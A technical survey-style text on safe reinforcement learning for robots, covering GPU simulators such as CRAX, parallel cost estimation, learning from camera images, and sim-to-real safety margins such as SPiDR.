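Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX on MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs. They compared it with Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks that exist in both. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies of the environment running in parallel, but CRAX kept speeding up as they added thousands more. CRAX peaked at about 1 million steps a second on Point Goal and Ant Velocity and 340,000 on Humanoid Velocity. These peaks are 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's.

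A standard training run in both HASARD and CRAX is 500 million steps. The table shows how long that takes at each of these speeds.

| Steps per second | Source of the figure | Time for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Safety-Gymnasium, default training software | 32 days |
| 3,000 | Safety-Gymnasium in parallel, slowest task | 46 hours |
| 20,000 | Safety-Gymnasium in parallel, fastest task | 7 hours |
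| 53,985 | HASARD, counted in frames | 2.6 hours |
| 621,000 | CRAX, training PPO on a robot arm | 13 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | CRAX, peak simulation speed | 8 minutes |

Tomilin and colleagues write that their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Eight algorithms, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds make 1,920 runs, or 960 billion steps. At 13 minutes per run, they would take about 17 days, so two weeks is plausible. The estimate for Safety-Gymnasium looks too low, because 960 billion steps would take a year and a half even at 20,000 steps a second, and ten years at 3,000.

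CRAX has eight tasks and eight robot bodies. Four of the tasks (Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity) descend from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new:

- In Height, a humanoid has to move forward while keeping its centre of mass below 1.30, 1.15 or 1.00 metres, depending on the level, as if under a low ceiling.
- In Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the floor.
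- In Reach, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target without any part of it crossing a hazard zone.
- In Pathway, a two-legged walker incurs a cost when it steps into a hazard zone. The cost grows with how far inside the zone the foot lands, and falling over costs extra.

Pathway has a constraint on foot placement, which Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium both lack. However, even plain PPO stayed within the limit on Levels 1 and 2, so only Level 3 tests whether a method can satisfy the constraint.

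A smaller project on PyPI, *mjx-safety-gym*, also ports Safety Gym to the GPU, but so far its only task is driving to a goal.

### Where the speed comes from

A GPU has thousands of small processors, which work fastest when all carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Simulating thousands of copies of one robot suits a GPU because every copy needs the same calculations at every step. A single copy would leave most of the GPU idle. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its original GPU version can be ten times slower than the ordinary version when simulating a single scene.

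Raw computing power explains less of CRAX's advantage than one might expect. In MuJoCo's own benchmark, a 64-core CPU simulated a humanoid at 1.8 million physics steps a second, and an A100 GPU simulated 950,000. If each action took ten physics steps, the CPU could simulate 180,000 actions a second, nine times the best figure for Safety-Gymnasium. The comparison is rough because the scenes differ, but it suggests that Safety-Gymnasium spends most of its time on something other than physics.

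One likely cause is data transfer between processors. In a conventional setup, the CPU simulates the robots and the GPU runs the neural network, so observations and actions have to pass between them at every step. *Craftax* (2024), a survival game for RL research that runs up to 4,096 copies on a GPU, avoids this by keeping both simulation and learning on the GPU. CRAX does the same and compiles the whole training loop into a single GPU program.

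### What happens to contacts

Contact detection is the part of physics simulation least suited to GPUs. A CPU saves time by skipping pairs of objects that are far apart, but the pairs it can skip differ between parallel copies of the simulation, and GPUs handle such branching badly. When MuJoCo's developers increased the number of humanoids in a scene from one to ten, the GPU version slowed down more than the CPU version.

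The original GPU version therefore simplifies contacts. It can't simulate collisions between cylinders and boxes, and it doesn't support soft bodies. Collisions between two complex convex shapes run reasonably fast only if each shape has fewer than about 32 vertices. Tomilin and colleagues list missing collision types among the limitations of CRAX.

A newer version for Nvidia GPUs, MJX-Warp, restores nearly all of these features and simulates a humanoid at almost 3 million steps a second. It lacks MuJoCo's "noslip" option, which counters the slow slipping of objects held by friction, so testing a gripper that holds a cup may still require the slower CPU version.

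Some of the recommended settings are also risky for safety research. MuJoCo's documentation advises users of the original GPU version to run the contact solver for as few iterations as stability allows, on the grounds that accurate forces matter little in reinforcement learning, where developers often add noise to the physics anyway. Small errors may matter little for reward, but they matter more for costs with a threshold, like the braking robot's collision. The documentation also suggests speeding up the simulation by listing only the contacts that matter. If the designer omits the pair "forearm and bystander", the arm passes through the bystander without incurring a cost.

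Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium on one closely matched task, in which the four-legged Ant must stay below 2.62 metres per second. They trained PPOLag on each version for 2 million steps with ten seeds. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost oscillating around the limit of 25, but CRAX reached these levels in about half the steps. The training programs and the contact calculations both differed, so the cause of this gap is unclear. The check also provides little evidence about crowded scenes, since the Ant touches only the floor.

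### More seeds per method

Two training runs with identical settings can end with very different policies, because chance affects the starting network and what the agent tries. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and report the average. Safety Gym's results used three seeds and HASARD's used five.

Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods on the first level of every CRAX task with 20 seeds to find out how many seeds are enough. With two seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent of the average on either side of it, compared with 40 percent for three seeds and 22 percent for five. Further seeds narrowed the interval only slowly.

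Suppose method A earns an average reward of 30 and method B earns 36, with five seeds each. If each interval extends 22 percent above and below the average, A's runs from 23 to 37 and B's from 28 to 44. Each interval contains the other method's average, so the experiment hasn't shown which method is better. With ten seeds on CRAX's easiest tasks, the interval extends only about 5 percent each way, which would be narrow enough to show that B is better. With ten seeds on the hardest tasks, it still extends about 30 percent each way, because some runs never learn anything useful.

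A narrow interval can mislead too. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped after three seeds would have had no sign that the interval was misleading.

The seed study's 1,280 runs take about 12 days at 13 minutes each. They would have taken a year in Safety-Gymnasium, which runs at 20,000 steps a second. Fast simulation also let Tomilin and colleagues try many settings for each method, some of which changed the method's reward severalfold.

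### Searching for rare failures

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 3 million episodes without a failure.

A test of 3 million episodes, with 1,000 steps per episode, requires 3 billion steps. This takes 193 days at 180 steps per second, 42 hours at 20,000, and 50 minutes at 1 million. At the fastest of these speeds, a researcher can correct the policy and repeat the whole test the same afternoon.

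Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes longer than ruling it out. To estimate a rate of one in a million with a standard error of about 10 percent, the tester needs around 100 failures, which takes 100 million episodes. This would take 28 hours even at 1 million steps a second, and more than 17 years at 180 steps a second.

A well-designed test can greatly reduce the computing power needed. Suppose a warehouse floor is wet in one episode out of 10,000, and a robot crashes in 1 percent of wet episodes but never on a dry floor. Its overall crash rate is one in a million. If the tester simulates only wet floors, 10,000 episodes should produce about 100 crashes. Dividing the observed crash rate by 10,000 gives the overall rate. The test needs 10 million steps, which even the slowest setup in the table above could finish in about 15 hours.

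*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), developed this idea for traffic. They trained the surrounding cars to behave dangerously at critical moments, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the resulting accidents would happen in normal driving. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The warehouse tester saved so much time by knowing in advance that water was the danger. Random testing can also find failures that nobody has thought of, provided the simulator can produce them. On a GPU, MJX can give every copy of the simulation its own friction, mass and motor strength, so one run can cover thousands of different floors.

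### Why short rollouts misjudge the cost

Running thousands of copies creates a problem for safe RL in particular. An algorithm such as PPO alternates between collecting steps from every copy and updating the policy. With so many copies, a few steps from each are enough for an update. But the cost limit applies to whole episodes, and few episodes finish within those steps.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, worked on this problem with robots that drive to goals among hazards. They ran 2,000 copies for ten steps each between updates, or 20,000 steps per update. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so if all copies start together, they all finish together, once every 100 updates. A training run had 500 updates, so the algorithm would receive the costs of finished episodes only five times. Those costs would also be out of date, because each episode's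 total covers 100 successive versions of the policy.

Danger varies during an episode, so multiplying the cost of the latest ten steps by 100 wouldn't reliably estimate the cost of the whole episode. If every robot starts in a clear area, the first ten steps have zero cost, and the estimate would be zero too.

Lim and Yoo adapted a remedy from ordinary RL called staggered resets. They divide the 2,000 copies into 100 groups of 20, each at a different point in the episode. While one group goes through steps 1 to 10, another goes through steps 11 to 20, and so on up to step 1,000. Together the groups cover a whole episode in every batch:

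estimated episode cost = sum over the 100 groups of each group's average cost in its ten steps

If the robots in an average group spend a mean of 0.3 steps out of ten in a hazard, the estimate is 30, which is above the limit of 25. All of these costs come from the current policy, so the algorithm can respond at the next update.

Two errors remain. A robot at step 500 got to its present position under older versions of the policy, which may have taken it closer to hazards than the current one would. The estimate is also noisy, because each group has only 20 robots. Lim and Yoo correct for both by requiring the estimated cost to stay below the limit by a safety margin. For the noise, the margin is:

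margin = √(2S² ln(2/δ)/E) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(E − 1))

E is the number of copies, δ is the accepted probability of error, S is the standard deviation of the estimates from individual copies, and R is the largest possible estimate from one copy. A robot that spends all ten of its steps in a hazard gives an estimated episode cost of 1,000, so R is 1,000. If δ is 5 percent and there are 2,000 copies, the second term alone is 4.3, a sixth of the cost limit. With 8,000 copies, it drops to 1.1.

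The table shows their results for CPO, averaged over eight seeds, with reward before the slash and cost after it. "Measured cost" is the estimate described above. "Predicted cost" comes from a network trained to forecast future cost.

| Resets and cost estimate | Copies | Point, no margin | Point, margin | Car, no margin | Car, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, last finished episode | 2,000 | 15.13 / 55.48 | not tested | 29.14 / 65.87 | not tested |
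| Staggered, measured cost | 2,000 | 14.57 / 27.08 | 7.56 / 13.88 | 25.12 / 28.63 | 18.52 / 14.38 |
| Staggered, measured cost | 4,000 | 17.28 / 26.27 | 13.42 / 20.00 | 27.57 / 26.87 | 24.38 / 18.43 |
| Staggered, measured cost | 8,000 | 21.23 / 27.02 | 18.83 / 21.19 | 32.17 / 26.52 | 29.57 / 21.06 |
| Staggered, predicted cost | 2,000 | 15.29 / 29.55 | 13.42 / 24.53 | 26.13 / 28.80 | 22.69 / 22.19 |
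| Staggered, predicted cost | 4,000 | 19.30 / 29.61 | 17.40 / 24.57 | 30.16 / 29.87 | 28.46 / 25.78 |
| Staggered, predicted cost | 8,000 | 21.46 / 27.82 | 20.55 / 26.91 | 32.67 / 29.75 | 31.21 / 26.37 |

When all copies started together, the cost was more than twice the limit of 25. Staggered resets with measured costs reduced it to 27 for Point and 29 for Car, with little loss of reward for Point and somewhat more for Car. Every result without a margin was above the limit. With the margin, measured costs kept both robots within the limit at all three sizes, but with predicted costs they exceeded it in three of the six cases, because the margin doesn't allow for prediction errors. In a separate test, nearly all of the improvement came from the margin for noise, and the correction for inherited positions had little effect by itself.

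The margin reduced Point's reward less when there were more copies. It halved the reward with 2,000 copies, but cut it by 11 percent with 8,000 and by only about 2 percent with 32,000. Runs with more copies also trained for more steps, because the number of updates stayed at 500. A run with 8,000 copies had four times as many steps as one with 2,000, which probably explains some of the higher rewards. But adding copies also worked better than lengthening rollouts when the total number of steps was the same. With the margin, 8,000 Point robots taking ten steps each got a reward of 18.8, compared with 16.4 for 2,000 robots taking 40 steps each, and they finished training sooner.

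CRAX has a simpler way to avoid waiting for finished episodes. It divides the cost limit by the episode length and compares the result with the average cost per step, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025 per step. This works if the batch is a fair sample of the whole episode. If all the robots are at the same stage of the episode, the average can mislead in the same way as the ten-step estimate.

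Fast simulators also favour methods that need a lot of data. For the same number of steps, Lim and Yoo's parallel training generally earned less reward on the driving tasks than conventional training with a few copies of the simulator and full episodes, but it took less time. SAC, which stores and reuses old experience, ran at a third of PPO's speed in CRAX because its irregular memory access suits a GPU less well. On a real robot, the number of steps matters far more than computing speed. At 20 decisions a second, 500 million steps would take 289 days of continuous operation, so a method that trains quickly on a GPU can be useless for learning on hardware.

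### Drawing images fast enough

Simulating cameras slows experiments further, because drawing an image can take 100 times as long as computing the physics. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2026), in *PyBatchRender*, note that conventional game engines often deliver only 2,000 to 4,000 frames a second to a training program, even for simple scenes. Much of the delay comes from passing messages between the engine and the training program.

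Rudakov and colleagues built their renderer on Panda3D, an ordinary game engine. It draws thousands of small scenes as tiles of one large picture and leaves the result in GPU memory, where the neural network can use it directly. On a scene with a cart and a pole, it produced 1.6 million images a second at 64 by 64 pixels. Madrona, a specialised renderer that works with MJX, reached 403,000 on the same type of GPU. Two robotics simulators, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill3, reached up to 50,000. Rudakov and colleagues took the competitors' figures from a 2025 paper, so newer versions may be faster, and their renderer doesn't simulate physics. With larger images of 512 by 512 pixels, its speed fell to 61,000 images a second and Madrona's to 19,000.

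Beyond a certain point, faster rendering hardly shortens training. Rudakov and colleagues estimate that a good PPO program can learn from 30,000 to 50,000 images a second on a high-end consumer GPU. In both camera tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), the source of the Madrona figures, updating the policy took longer than rendering.

CRAX is many times faster than HASARD when the policy learns from a state vector, but the gap is much smaller when it learns from images. A learner limited to 50,000 frames a second would need almost three hours for 500 million steps, however fast the physics runs. That rate is two to four times HASARD's estimated 13,500 decisions a second, though the two figures come from different hardware and networks. Fast rendering is more useful for testing a finished policy, because the network still has to process every image but no longer has to learn from it.

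Game worlds can run on GPUs too. *JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, 2026) rebuilds the graphics method of Wolfenstein 3D, a predecessor of Doom. For each column of the image, the program follows a straight line from the player to the nearest wall and shades the wall according to its distance. This method is so simple that JAXenstein ran about six times as fast as ViZDoom on one CPU core, or three times as fast when ViZDoom didn't have to shrink its images. However, its worlds can't have stairs, jumps or differences in height, so it couldn't reproduce HASARD's cave descent or the lava platforms at HASARD's higher levels.

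A much faster simulator doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026), an agent on a flat grid has to build a factory that produces a rocket. Training runs at roughly 2 million steps a second on a single GPU, so one billion steps take about eight minutes. PPO reached 17.7 of 25 milestones after 1.5 billion steps and made no further progress in the next 8.5 billion, while a hand-written program reached all 25 on every map. The PPO agent built machines but never arranged them into a working production line. Learning from camera images can be just as hard. In CRAX, 500 million steps weren't enough to learn most of the tasks from images.

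## What changes when the agent must see

CRAX's agents may have failed to learn most tasks from images because they needed more than 500 million steps. Learning to pick out hazards in an image takes time, and longer training or a better network can help. But a camera also leaves out information that a state vector contains, and an agent without this information can't act as well as one that has it, however long it trains.

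### Hazards outside the picture

A CMDP assumes that the agent knows the full state. An agent with a camera sees only part of it, but still incurs a cost for hazards it can't see. Tomilin and colleagues therefore describe HASARD, where the agent has a 90-degree view, as a constrained partially observable Markov decision process.

Suppose a robot faces a bare wall and can earn 1 point by reversing. Half the time there is a hazard behind it, which it passed on the way in, and reversing into the hazard costs 10. The average cost must not exceed 2. The robot sees the same image whether or not the hazard is there, so without memory it must reverse equally often in both cases. It can reverse at most 40 percent of the time, for an average cost of 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 and an average reward of 0.4. A robot that remembers the hazard can reverse every time the way is clear and 40 percent of the time when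 it isn't. Its average cost is also 2, but its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The first robot could not earn more than 0.4 within the limit however long it trained, because it has to be cautious even when the way is clear. In this respect, vision changes the problem of safe learning, because a good policy then depends on what the agent saw earlier as well as what it sees now.

HASARD's agents have a memory, a recurrent layer that carries 512 numbers from one decision to the next. But training adjusts the network over stretches of 32 decisions, about 3.7 seconds of game time, so the network gets little direct training in remembering a hazard it saw ten seconds ago. This may be one reason the agents handled the dark periods in Remedy Rush so much worse than the human player did.

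### The same tasks with and without a camera

CRAX allows a more controlled comparison because the task and physics stay the same when the observation changes. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on Level 1 with ten seeds each, using three kinds of observation: the state vector, images from a camera on the robot, and images from a camera outside it. The images were 64 by 64 pixels.

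The agents learned useful policies from images in only three of the eight tasks: Goal, Push and Circle. In those three, every method earned less reward with the on-board camera than with the state vector, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block in Push. Images also made results vary more between seeds and made the cost limit harder to meet. The safe methods gave up reward but still did not reliably stay within the limit.

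In the other five tasks, even PPO learned nothing useful from images. PPO trains without the safety constraint, so the constraint can't be the reason for the failure. The three tasks that worked all use the Point robot, which is easy to steer. The five that failed use a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a six-legged robot and an arm.

Missing information may explain some of these failures. In the image experiments, the agent sees one frame at a time, and the listed settings include no memory layer. In Humanoid Velocity, the agent incurs a cost whenever it moves faster than 1.41 metres per second, but a single image doesn't show speed, whereas the state vector includes the speed of every joint. A real humanoid would also have joint sensors, so its designers would have no reason to make it walk from camera images alone. The five failures are therefore better evidence about controlling a complicated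 body from single images than about recognising hazards.

Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the outside camera's poor results, because in Circle that camera looks down on the arena from a fixed position and should show more of the layout than the on-board camera does. The results may be poor because the robot and the hazards take up only a few pixels. The agent also has to find itself in the image before it can work out where the hazards are relative to itself.

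Three features of the experiment probably made learning from images harder than necessary. First, the agents learned to interpret images from scratch, guided only by reward and cost, whereas many robotics researchers start from a network that already recognises objects or estimates depth. Second, the policy, the network that chooses actions, shared its image-processing layers with the critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost. Critics are needed only during training, so in a simulator they can use the exact state even if the policy sees only images. CRAX supports this, but the published settings for the image experiments don't use it. Third, Tomilin and colleagues tested no methods that learn a model of the environment, as ReQueST does.

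### What labels and depth maps add

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues tried making the images easier to interpret. The Doom engine can identify the object each pixel belongs to, so they replaced the textures with one fixed colour for each of 14 categories, such as a weapon type, an obstacle type or a wall. They trained PPOPID on these images in Level 2 of Armament Burden, which they chose for its varied textures and many objects. Reward rose by 21 percent, while the safety cost stayed similar.

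This test isolates recognition because the agent no longer has to tell a rocket launcher from a patterned wall, but it still has a narrow view and has to plan. PPOPID's reward on this level was 5.50 in the main experiment, so a 21 percent increase would bring it to about 6.7. The human player scored 16.85 with ordinary images. Perfect labels would close only about a tenth of that gap, and most of the rest probably comes from planning, memory and the human's larger set of controls.

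In the second test, adding a depth map, which gives each pixel's distance on a scale from 0 to 255, raised PPO's reward on Level 2 of Precipice Plunge by 34 percent. The paper presents this as evidence that depth matters for descending safely, but PPO ignores cost, and the paper reports no cost for this test. The result shows that an agent can descend further when given depth information, but not that it falls less.

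Each test used only one method on one level of one task, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how much labels or depth help.

Some simple geometry shows why judging depth is hard in small images. Suppose a camera is at height h above a flat floor, looking straight ahead. A point on the floor at distance d then appears this far below the centre of the image:

rows below centre = f × h/d

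where f is the focal length in pixels, which is 32 for a 64-pixel image with a 90-degree view. For a camera 0.3 metres above the floor, a hazard 2 metres away appears 4.8 rows below the centre, and one 2.5 metres away appears 3.8 rows below. A difference of half a metre therefore moves the hazard by only about one pixel. In an image ten times as wide, it would move by ten pixels. At half a metre, even the small image is accurate to within about 3 centimetres. Low resolution thus matters most for fast robots, which have to start braking while the hazard is still far away.

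### From Doom to scanned homes

HASARD's Doom images are useful for studying narrow views, objects that hide other objects, and poor light. The walls and items have the same few textures every time, so an agent can learn to recognise them without learning anything that would help it recognise real objects such as chairs. Images from real cameras also have glare, blur and sensor noise, which HASARD doesn't simulate.

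Safety Gym's camera images show only basic geometric shapes. Ji and colleagues built more realistic scenes for Safety-Gymnasium, where agents can receive colour images with or without depth. The three settings are a building, a race and a Formula One track. The scenes combine cameras with MuJoCo's robots, so an agent can see a hazard in time but still fail to stop.

Driving simulators add traffic. CARLA renders realistic streets, and researchers have adapted it for safety by penalising collisions and excessive lane changes. MetaDrive is lighter to run and can supply either images or other observations. Both can test whether an agent notices a car pulling out, unlike Safety-Gymnasium, whose hazards stand still or follow fixed paths. But their streets are still simulated, and success on a road is little evidence that a robot would be safe in a kitchen.

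A fourth approach uses scans of real buildings. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation in homes and other interiors from HM3D, a collection of 3D scans, with 800 scenes for training and another 50 for the final test. The robot is a cylinder with a radius of 18 centimetres. It receives 256-by-256-pixel images and the position of its next goal, and at each step it moves 25 centimetres or turns 30 degrees. An episode contains up to 32 goals, each 4 to 8 metres away, and ends at the first collision.

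The table shows results in the 50 test scenes. NoMaD learns by imitating recorded routes, and the other methods learn by trial and error. DD-PPO is a version of PPO that spreads training over several GPUs, in this case eight.

| Method | Input | Goals reached per episode | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | Colour images | 4.52 | 31.0 |
| PPO | Colour images | 8.68 | 15.5 |
| PPOLag | Colour images | 9.02 | 13.7 |
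| DD-PPO | Colour images | 13.90 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO | Colour and estimated depth | 20.79 | 3.6 |
| DD-PPO | Colour and exact depth | 22.99 | 1.8 |

Adding a safety constraint to PPO reduced collisions by only 12 percent. One likely reason is that a collision ends the episode, so plain PPO already loses any goals it could still have reached. PPOLag also far exceeded its cost limit, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.0001. If the limit is per episode, it allows one collision in 10,000 episodes. Even if it is per step, PPOLag's 13.7 collisions per kilometre amount to about one every 290 forward steps, more than 30 times the limit.

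Depth helped far more. Estimated depth from Depth Anything V2, a network pre-trained to judge distance from ordinary images, cut DD-PPO's collisions by 59 percent. Replacing the estimates with exact depth from the simulator halved the remaining collisions. HASARD's finding that depth helps therefore also holds in a very different simulator, measured by collisions rather than reward. The improvement from estimated depth also supports the view that vision partly just slows learning, because the pre-trained network extracted information that the camera images already contained.

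RVN-Bench looks more like a real home than the other testbeds, but its physics is simpler than Doom's in some ways. The robot stops when its path is blocked, and the simulator counts a collision. The simulator doesn't model contact forces, so brushing against a curtain counts the same as hitting a glass table. Nothing else in the scenes moves, so the benchmark can't test whether the robot would avoid a child or a dog.

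### From synthetic images to real cameras

Researchers have been transferring policies from synthetic to real images since at least 2016, when Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine showed that a small drone trained only in rendered corridors could avoid collisions in real ones. They varied the textures, lighting and furniture at random, so the rendered corridors didn't have to look real. This was an early use of domain randomization for camera images.

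Lee and colleagues tested three versions of NoMaD on a real wheeled robot in offices and a house, over 20 episodes. The versions were trained on 54 hours of real navigation data, 828 hours of simulated data, or both. The simulation-trained version reached its first goal in 60 percent of episodes, compared with 30 percent for the version trained on real data and 75 percent for the one trained on both. With only 20 episodes, chance could explain some of these differences. The simulated data set was also 15 times as large as the real one, so the comparison doesn't show that an hour of synthetic images is as useful as an hour of real ones.

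The collision rates are less encouraging. The simulation-trained version had 31.0 collisions per kilometre in the simulated test scenes but 196.4 in the real buildings, or about one every 5 metres. The version trained only on real images had 223.5, so synthetic images can't be the whole explanation. The motors, the camera, the layout of the rooms and the small amount of real training data may all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

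*GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) narrows the visual part of the sim-to-real gap by building training scenes from photographs and videos. A neural network first works out where the camera was for each frame and where the visible surfaces are. From this, the software builds two matching copies of the scene. One is a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, which the physics simulator uses to detect contact. The other is a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids, called Gaussian splats, which reproduce the look of the scene from any nearby viewpoint. As a robot moves through the mesh, the software renders its camera view from the splats.

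Before GaussGym, NeRF2Real also reconstructed real scenes, but it rendered them slowly and people had to clean up the meshes by hand. LucidSim, another earlier system, used an image generator to turn simulated depth maps into realistic frames, but consecutive frames weren't always consistent. GaussGym offers 2,500 scenes and renders them fast enough to train thousands of robots in parallel. It also imitates motion blur by averaging several images along the camera's path, which matters for a legged robot because its camera jolts with every step.

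In one experiment, a robot had to cross a field of obstacles with a yellow patch on the floor, and received a penalty for stepping on the patch. An agent with colour images learned to walk around it. An agent with only depth images walked straight through, because the patch was as flat as the rest of the floor. Many real hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing or a painted line around a machine, are also marked only by colour. Including the distance to the patch in the state vector removes this problem, because the agent no longer has to detect the hazard from images. The experiment was a single demonstration in simulation, and it used a penalty rather than a cost limit.

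Escontrela and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs from colour images, and it climbed real stairs without further training. It placed its feet less precisely than in simulation, and they didn't test it on unfamiliar staircases. Robots can climb stairs without a camera, so the result doesn't show how much the images helped. Escontrela and colleagues call visual transfer "a difficult and largely unsolved problem".

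One difficulty is delay. GaussGym's simulated camera takes ten images a second, while the robot adjusts its joints 50 times a second, so most adjustments rely on an image that is out of date. The braking robot from earlier stopped only 5 centimetres from the wall on a dry floor. At 2 metres per second, an image that is a tenth of a second old shows the wall 20 centimetres too far away, so the robot would brake too late and hit it, even if it recognised the wall perfectly.

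### Working out the cost from images

Vision also changes how researchers measure safety. In a simulator, the engine records whether the robot touched a vase and can assign the cost automatically. With real camera footage, someone or something has to decide at each moment whether the robot is behaving safely. Escontrela and colleagues had to write their cost rules by hand, and GaussGym has no automatic way to penalise, say, walking in the road instead of on the pavement.

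This problem has become more pressing with vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the CMDP framework to such a model. The method is to define safety requirements, provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and use safe RL to train the model to avoid them. On long tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, this cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58 percent and raised task performance by 3.85 percent.

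So a cost constraint can work with images and a large pre-trained model, which CRAX's small networks might lead one to doubt. But a percentage reduction in cost doesn't show whether the robot is safe enough. If the original cost was 100, the remaining cost is about 16, which meets a limit of 25 but not a limit of 5.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal, and that nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is running. It adds a separate safety layer that restricts the robot's actions during use and needs no training. The objection applies to any policy trained under an average cost limit, with or without a camera. A safety layer still depends on perception, because it needs the locations of the hazards.

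Two later methods try to estimate the safety cost from images. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a second vision-language model to score scenes for safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label the cost by hand. It learns from these scores to estimate which situations the robot can still keep safe. It maximises reward in those situations and switches to recovery near their boundary. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the safety cost by 57 percent on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a network to predict future video from the robot's actions, and estimates the safety cost of the predicted scenes. This resembles ReQueST, which also let an agent learn about danger in a learned simulator.

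Both methods add a new source of error. If the scoring model fails to detect a knife on a worktop, the robot learns that knocking the knife off carries no penalty, and its measured cost stays low. A simulator records the true cost, so a researcher can compare it with the scores from images and count how many hazards the scoring model misses.

### Images without a game engine

The evidence favours testing with images but gives no reason to prefer game engines. Some hazards, such as the yellow patch, are visible only to a colour camera, and RVN-Bench shows that better depth perception prevents many collisions. Neither result came from a game engine, and Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX and GaussGym all combine camera images with a physics simulator.

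The argument for studying vision separately from difficult motor control is stronger, but it supports using a simple robot rather than a simple engine. CRAX's Point robot is about as easy to steer as a Doom character, and it was the only one of CRAX's robots that learned from images. HASARD's remaining advantage is its tasks, which test memory and planning more than driving between hazards does. Researchers could build similar tasks in a physics simulator, but doing so would take work.

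Simulating some hazards requires both vision and physics. To cross a wet floor safely, a robot has to notice the shine and slow down because its wheels will grip less. HASARD has no slippery floors. GaussGym gives every surface the same friction, so a reconstructed patch of ice looks slippery but has as much grip as carpet. A physics simulator can vary friction along with appearance, and a robot trained in it could learn to slow down before it reaches the ice.

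## Do policies that are safe in simulation stay safe on real robots?

A robot that has learned to slow down for simulated ice may not slow down enough for real ice. Policies usually lose some performance when they move from a simulator to a real robot, and developers can often accept that loss. But a policy that exceeds its cost limit has failed, even if it performs well otherwise.

### Why safety transfers worse than reward

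Suppose a wheeled robot is limited to 25 hazard steps per episode, and its trained policy reaches 26 goals with 24 hazard steps in simulation. If both figures are 10 percent worse on the real floor, the robot reaches about 23 goals, which is still useful, but its hazard steps rise to 26.4, which is over the limit. A policy with 24 hazard steps in simulation stays within the limit only if that number rises by no more than 4 percent, whereas a policy with 12 would stay within it even if the number doubled.

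Training tends to push the cost up to the limit, because a policy that is still below it could earn more reward by taking shortcuts through hazards. PPOPID, for example, ended close to the limit on most of HASARD's Level 1 tasks. Some algorithms stay well below the limit. When Tomilin and colleagues combined SAC with an adjustable penalty in CRAX, the cost settled at 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, against a limit of 25. PPOLag used most of the limit on both tasks and earned more reward. On a robot, the unused cost would be a safety margin, even though it looks like a weakness in a benchmark table.

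Optimisation also exploits the simulator's errors. If the simulator overstates the grip on one bend, it understates the cost of taking that bend fast, so the trained policy takes it fast on every lap. The real cost is therefore more likely to be above the simulated cost than below it.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which any simulator error, however small, makes the trained policy unsafe. At the start, the agent chooses between action A, which in the simulator leads to a risky zone with a probability of, say, 51 percent, and action B, which leads there with a probability of 50 percent. Each step in the zone adds a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1, so each totals 99 over the episode with a discount factor of 0.99. Training picks A because it has the higher expected reward and its expected cost in the simulator, 50.49, is exactly the limit. In reality, both probabilities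 are one percentage point higher, so A's expected cost is 51.48 and only B is safe. Domain randomization doesn't help here, because every simulator in the set has the same error.

### How SPiDR adds a safety margin

SPiDR makes the agent more cautious where the simulator is least reliable. It rests on this bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between the simulated and real next states

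L is the most that the future cost can change when the state moves by one unit. This bound accounts for the size of a mismatch, whereas the bound that Tangri and Calliess use counts a robot that is even a millimetre out of place as a complete mismatch.

The developer can't calculate the distance without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between randomized simulators:

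1. The developer draws many random settings, such as different masses and motor strengths, and simulates a copy of the robot under each.
2. At every step, the program also gives the robot's current state and action to several other simulators with different settings, and records the next state that each predicts.
3. It computes the variance of the predictions for each component of the state and adds these variances together.
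4. It multiplies the total by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the cost of that step.
5. An ordinary safe RL method trains on the reward and the increased cost, with the limit unchanged.

Suppose four simulators have floors with friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a wheeled robot brakes as hard as it can from 2 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, the simulators predict speeds between 1.2 and 1.8 m/s, with a variance of about 0.05. If λ is 10, this step adds a penalty of 0.5. If the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead, all four floors have enough grip, so the predictions agree and the step adds no penalty. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by braking early and gently, which is also safer on a floor whose friction is unknown.

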